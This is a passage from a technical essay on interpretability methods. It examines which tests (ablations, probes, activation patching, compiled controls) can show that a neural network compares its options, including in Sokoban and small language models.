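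A choice that changes when only a rival's score changes is weak evidence of a learned comparison, because the softmax, or the ordinary code that picks the highest output score, can produce that change. Even if a network scores each option with a separate function, so that no unit receives information about two options, raising one option's score far enough changes the choice. A more informative test is whether an option's own score, measured before the softmax and the output, falls when only a rival's value rises. It doesn't fall in the four-number transformer, but it does in the Sokoban network, because the directions inhibit each other.

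A control can also measure how much softmax alone contributes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies attention heads that copy names. When a name occurs twice, the two occurrences share a fixed amount of attention, which can weaken the copying without any learned rule. The control keeps the total attention on the two occurrences the same, splits it equally between them and leaves the value vectors unchanged. Only an effect beyond the control's suggests that the head has learned to route attention between the occurrences.

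Sharp attention has even more possible causes. A head that always attends to the previous token puts nearly all its weight on one item, whatever the values are. A filter head can put nearly all its weight on the only fruit in a list. In the compiled counting program, the second head attends only to the largest number, but the first head makes the comparisons. A correct choice also doesn't require sharp attention. For the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the idealised four-number model outputs 50 with only 0.53 of the attention weight on it.

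Another proposed sign is that the choice stays the same when all the scores rise by the same amount. This is true of any softmax, even in an untrained network, so the test is more useful when applied to the inputs. If 4 and 6 become 7 and 9, a comparator still picks the second number, but a unit that switches on above 5 now responds to both. Some comparators still react to a common increase. When the options inhibit each other, raising the evidence for both speeds up the response.

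### Settling times and negative weights

MAXNET settles more slowly near a tie, but a race between accumulators that never affect one another can also slow down there. In many experiments the evidence for the two options has a fixed total, so a smaller gap also means weaker evidence for the leader, which then takes longer to reach the threshold. The table compares a race with a threshold of 24 to the mutually inhibiting pair with a threshold of 8 from the section on two-choice decisions.

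| Evidence at every step | Independent race | Mutual inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 6, 4 | 4 steps | 3 steps |
| 6, 5 | 4 steps | 5 steps |

Both take longer in the second row than in the first. Between the second row and the third, only the rival's evidence changes, and the race takes the same time in both. Slower settling is therefore a sign of comparison only if the leader's evidence stays fixed. Even then, it does not identify the mechanism, because subtraction at the input would also slow the response. A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so it has no settling time to measure within a token.

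Negative weights between candidates are a more direct sign, but they are not enough on their own. The suppressing head in the list sorter has them, and removing it leaves the accuracy unchanged. Such a head can also be left over from earlier training. Urdshals and Urdshals took a model with a suppressing head and trained it further on ordinary random lists. Training on these lists normally leads the heads to split the range of numbers, but the suppressing head remained.

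An ablation can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to competition. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the Sokoban network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network evidently needs its stored plan, but this result does not show whether the directions compete.

Setting neurons to zero also can't show whether they carry information about the options or just supply a constant signal that the model depends on. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates this in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, choosing between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, whereas doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to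 new questions. But replacing their values with those from other questions hardly changed the lead. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on a constant signal, and there was no evidence that this signal carried anything about the particular cities.

A connection between two candidates could supply constant inhibition that keeps all but the strongest inactive. Removing it would then leave several active, just as it would if the candidates were really competing. Replacing the rival's signal with its average, or with its value from another input, can distinguish the two cases. If a single winner still emerges in the same way, the inhibition did not depend on the rival's activity for that input. This is less of a concern in the Sokoban network, because a kernel multiplies the rival channel's activity and so contributes nothing when that activity is zero.

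### Differences inside the network

A linear probe reads a weighted sum of activities. If two option values, a and b, can each be read from a layer this way, then so can a − b, because the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. Finding the difference with a linear probe therefore shows only that both values are present, not that the network compares them.

The maximum of a and b is correlated with their average, so a linear readout can partly predict it before the network has compared them. If a and b are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the best linear readout explains 73% of the variance in max(a, b). In that case, a probe for the maximum is evidence of comparison only if it explains more than 73%.

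Finding the difference in the weights, as ARC did with the running maximum, is stronger evidence. The network must also use the value, and showing that it does requires an intervention. Earlier researchers had used probes on the Sokoban network to predict the player's moves. Editing the network's state along those probes' directions produced the intended move in 20.7% of tests, while editing the path channels for the player did so in 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

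Correct choices on new combinations of values show that a network isn't just looking up memorized training examples. They rule out another shortcut only if that shortcut would give wrong answers on those combinations. *LOOPER* (2020), which presents a method for inferring algorithms from neural activity, describes a recurrent network trained on a working-memory task with a flawed set of inputs. The network exploited the flaw and performed about as well as one trained on the proper inputs. The researchers could predict from its mechanism, with nearly 100% accuracy, which new combinations it would consistently get wrong. It handled other new combinations correctly, so testing only those would not have revealed the flaw.

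### Three selectors that agree on the training inputs

A toy task shows how to separate the explanations. The input is a pair of different whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the output is "first" or "second", depending on which is larger. The eight training pairs all add up to 10: (9, 1), (8, 2), (7, 3), (6, 4) and the same pairs reversed. Three selectors get all eight right:

- The table stores the answers to these eight pairs and answers "first" to any other.
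- The threshold selector answers "first" if the first number is above 5, and ignores the second number.
- The comparator answers "first" if the first number is larger than the second.

| Test | Table | Threshold | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair (7, 2) | First | First | First |
| New pair (4, 2) | First | Second | First |
| New pair (3, 5) | First | Second | Second |
| Add 3 to both numbers in (4, 6) | First | First | Second |
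| Run on (7, 3), but replace the internal copy of the 3 with an 8 | First | First | Second |

The pair (7, 2) is new, but all three selectors give the same answer to it. Each test has only two possible answers, so telling three selectors apart takes at least two tests. The pairs (4, 2) and (3, 5) are enough, because each selector gives a different combination of answers to them.

These tests cannot distinguish the comparator from a bigger table that stores the right answers to all 72 pairs of different numbers, because the two mechanisms agree on every input. But the two mechanisms respond differently to internal changes. Changing one stored answer in the table does not affect the others. Adding 1.5 to the first number inside the comparator changes the answers for all eight pairs in which the second number is exactly 1 larger.

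*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) quantifies this idea by counting the independent ways a network's output probabilities can change. For a network that adds two numbers modulo p and outputs a probability for each of the p possible answers, a table allows p²(p − 1) independent changes, while a rule shared by all inputs allows p − 1. For p = 11, the counts are 1,210 and 10, even if the table and the rule make identical predictions.

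But the count depends on which changes one permits. An ordinary trained network allowed 1,210 independent changes when Lžičař could adjust all its weights, and 10 when only changes of the shared kind counted. For smaller p, networks with random weights gave the same counts as trained ones. A researcher therefore has to propose a mechanism first and find other evidence for it.

### Patches that change the choice for the wrong reason

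In the last row of the toy table, the researcher knows where the second number is stored, but in a trained network the researcher must also find it. The usual tool for this is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that there are many subtleties in applying the method and interpreting its results.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way that patching along a single direction can mislead. Suppose part of a network's state consists of two numbers. The first differs between two inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is the same on both inputs, so it is "dormant" in the paper's terminology. Let the state be (0, 0) on one input and (2, 0) on the other. Copying the whole state from the second input to the first gives (2, 0), and the output does not change. Copying only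 the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (1, 1). The output changes because the dormant number is now 1, a value it had on neither input.

The network doesn't use the first number, but if that number happened to be the difference between two options' scores, this patch would seem to show that the network chooses by that difference.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1), gives (1, −1). The two diagonal patches change the second number by +1 and −1, which add up to the zero change from patching the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction.

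Training can select such parts. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, learns which direction to patch so that the output follows a proposed algorithm. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a direction learned this way, just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that the patch was trained to match the effect of the full replacement.

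Much of the excess came through attention. This matters for studying selection because a learned patch can redirect attention and help create the winner it was used to explain. Patching the whole state at the same place involves no learning and gives a reference value.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between their states may be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task on 100% of interventions, although they could not do the task. The proof does not apply when the translation has to be linear. Researchers who claim to have found a comparator therefore need to limit the complexity of the translation and run a control with random weights.

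Near-ties cause another problem, because almost any change to the network can reverse the choice. Yavuz also studied two-step questions in three language models and patched 12 neurons to make the model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Two separate subsets of the 12 could each change the answer alone on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original lead was small, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory, but it suggests that a component's ability to reverse a close decision is weak evidence that it makes the comparison. The Sokoban test also used two nearly equal paths, but it measured whether both stayed active, which is harder to attribute to an arbitrary disturbance.

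### Several explanations for one network

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) gives exact weights for a chain of comparisons, an alternative to the tournament. For four numbers, the chain compares the first two, then the larger of those with the third, and then the largest so far with the fourth. Only the tournament computes the larger of the third and fourth numbers as an intermediate step. Both designs compare the numbers, but no test of inputs and outputs could reveal which one a network uses.

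Examining a network's internals does not always show which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

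Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Some of those networks may have learned the gate "a and not b", which is the same as a > b when a and b are single bits.

Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. According to Méloux and colleagues, the developers of distributed alignment search answered the criticism about dormant directions by saying that their explanations can still be used to predict and control the network. If the question is only whether a network compares its options, several explanations are acceptable as long as they all include a comparison. In the toy task, one would have to rule both a full table and a comparator in or out before saying that the network compares its options.

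The circuits that researchers find in language models also vary with the examples they use. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in examples with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may handle different examples of one task by different mechanisms, which the usual methods merge into a single circuit. A selector might use one mechanism when one value is clearly the largest and another when the top values are nearly tied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, so damage from removing one is little evidence about the task being studied. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but varied from example to example.

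In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share a mechanism without identifying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, and assume that the variants keep its mechanism. Then they check whether a network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. The score is 1 if either is equally likely to be closer and 0 if the variant is always closer.

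They tested the method on six hand-written transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers were nearly the same. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the "Mary and John" task, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

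The same method could compare a trained selector with a compiled comparator and a compiled threshold program. A high score would be informative, but a low one would not rule out comparison, because the trained network might compare its options in another way.

Lžičař tested such methods on transformers compiled to detect a particular pair of adjacent tokens. At intermediate steps, the pair of directions the compiler had used explained the effect of an ablation almost perfectly, while the best of 500 random pairs left an error of 1% to 6%. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. Interventions may therefore fail to distinguish between mechanisms when made close to the output, where every classifier picks its highest score.

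### The most convincing combination of tests and its cost

No single sign is enough, but a few tests together would leave little room for other explanations:

1. On new inputs, keep one candidate's value fixed and vary its rival's, then raise both. Choose values for which a table, a threshold and a comparator would give different answers.
2. Upstream of any softmax, find the signal through which the rival affects the candidate, and replace it with its value from other inputs. The choice should switch where the rival's new value passes the candidate's, and this switching point should move when the candidate's value changes. With a fixed threshold it would stay put.
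3. Cut the connection. Several candidates should stay active, and constant inhibition of the same average strength should not restore the original choice.
4. Repeat the tests on a compiled comparator, a compiled threshold selector and a network with random weights. Only the comparator should pass.

A head like the one in the four-number transformer could not pass the second and third tests, because its candidates interact only in the softmax. The evidence that it compares them must instead be that its trained scores rise with the compared value across the whole range. Gross and colleagues established this from the weights, and their worst-case proofs serve as the most severe kind of ablation.

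The second test is practical to run on a large model. With four options there are 12 ordered pairs of candidate and rival. Testing ten values for each member of every pair, in 100 different lists, takes 120,000 runs. Repeating this for each of the 79 filter heads in Llama-70B takes about 9.5 million runs. At roughly two operations per weight per token and 100 tokens per prompt, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/2,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

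Combinations of components are harder to test. Yavuz could try all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 79 heads have about 6 × 10²³ subsets. Researchers would have to sample these or rely on a theory of which heads work together. They would also have to test near-ties and clear winners separately, and short and long lists separately, in case the model handles them differently.

Finding the signal to replace in the second test takes more work. Even in ARC's 432-parameter network, most neurons still have no short description. Sun and Toneva propose studying a small model in place of a large one when the two share a mechanism, and their results on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters support this for the "Mary and John" task. But they made the variants using circuits that other researchers had already found in both models, so this shortcut still requires a circuit search in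 the large one.
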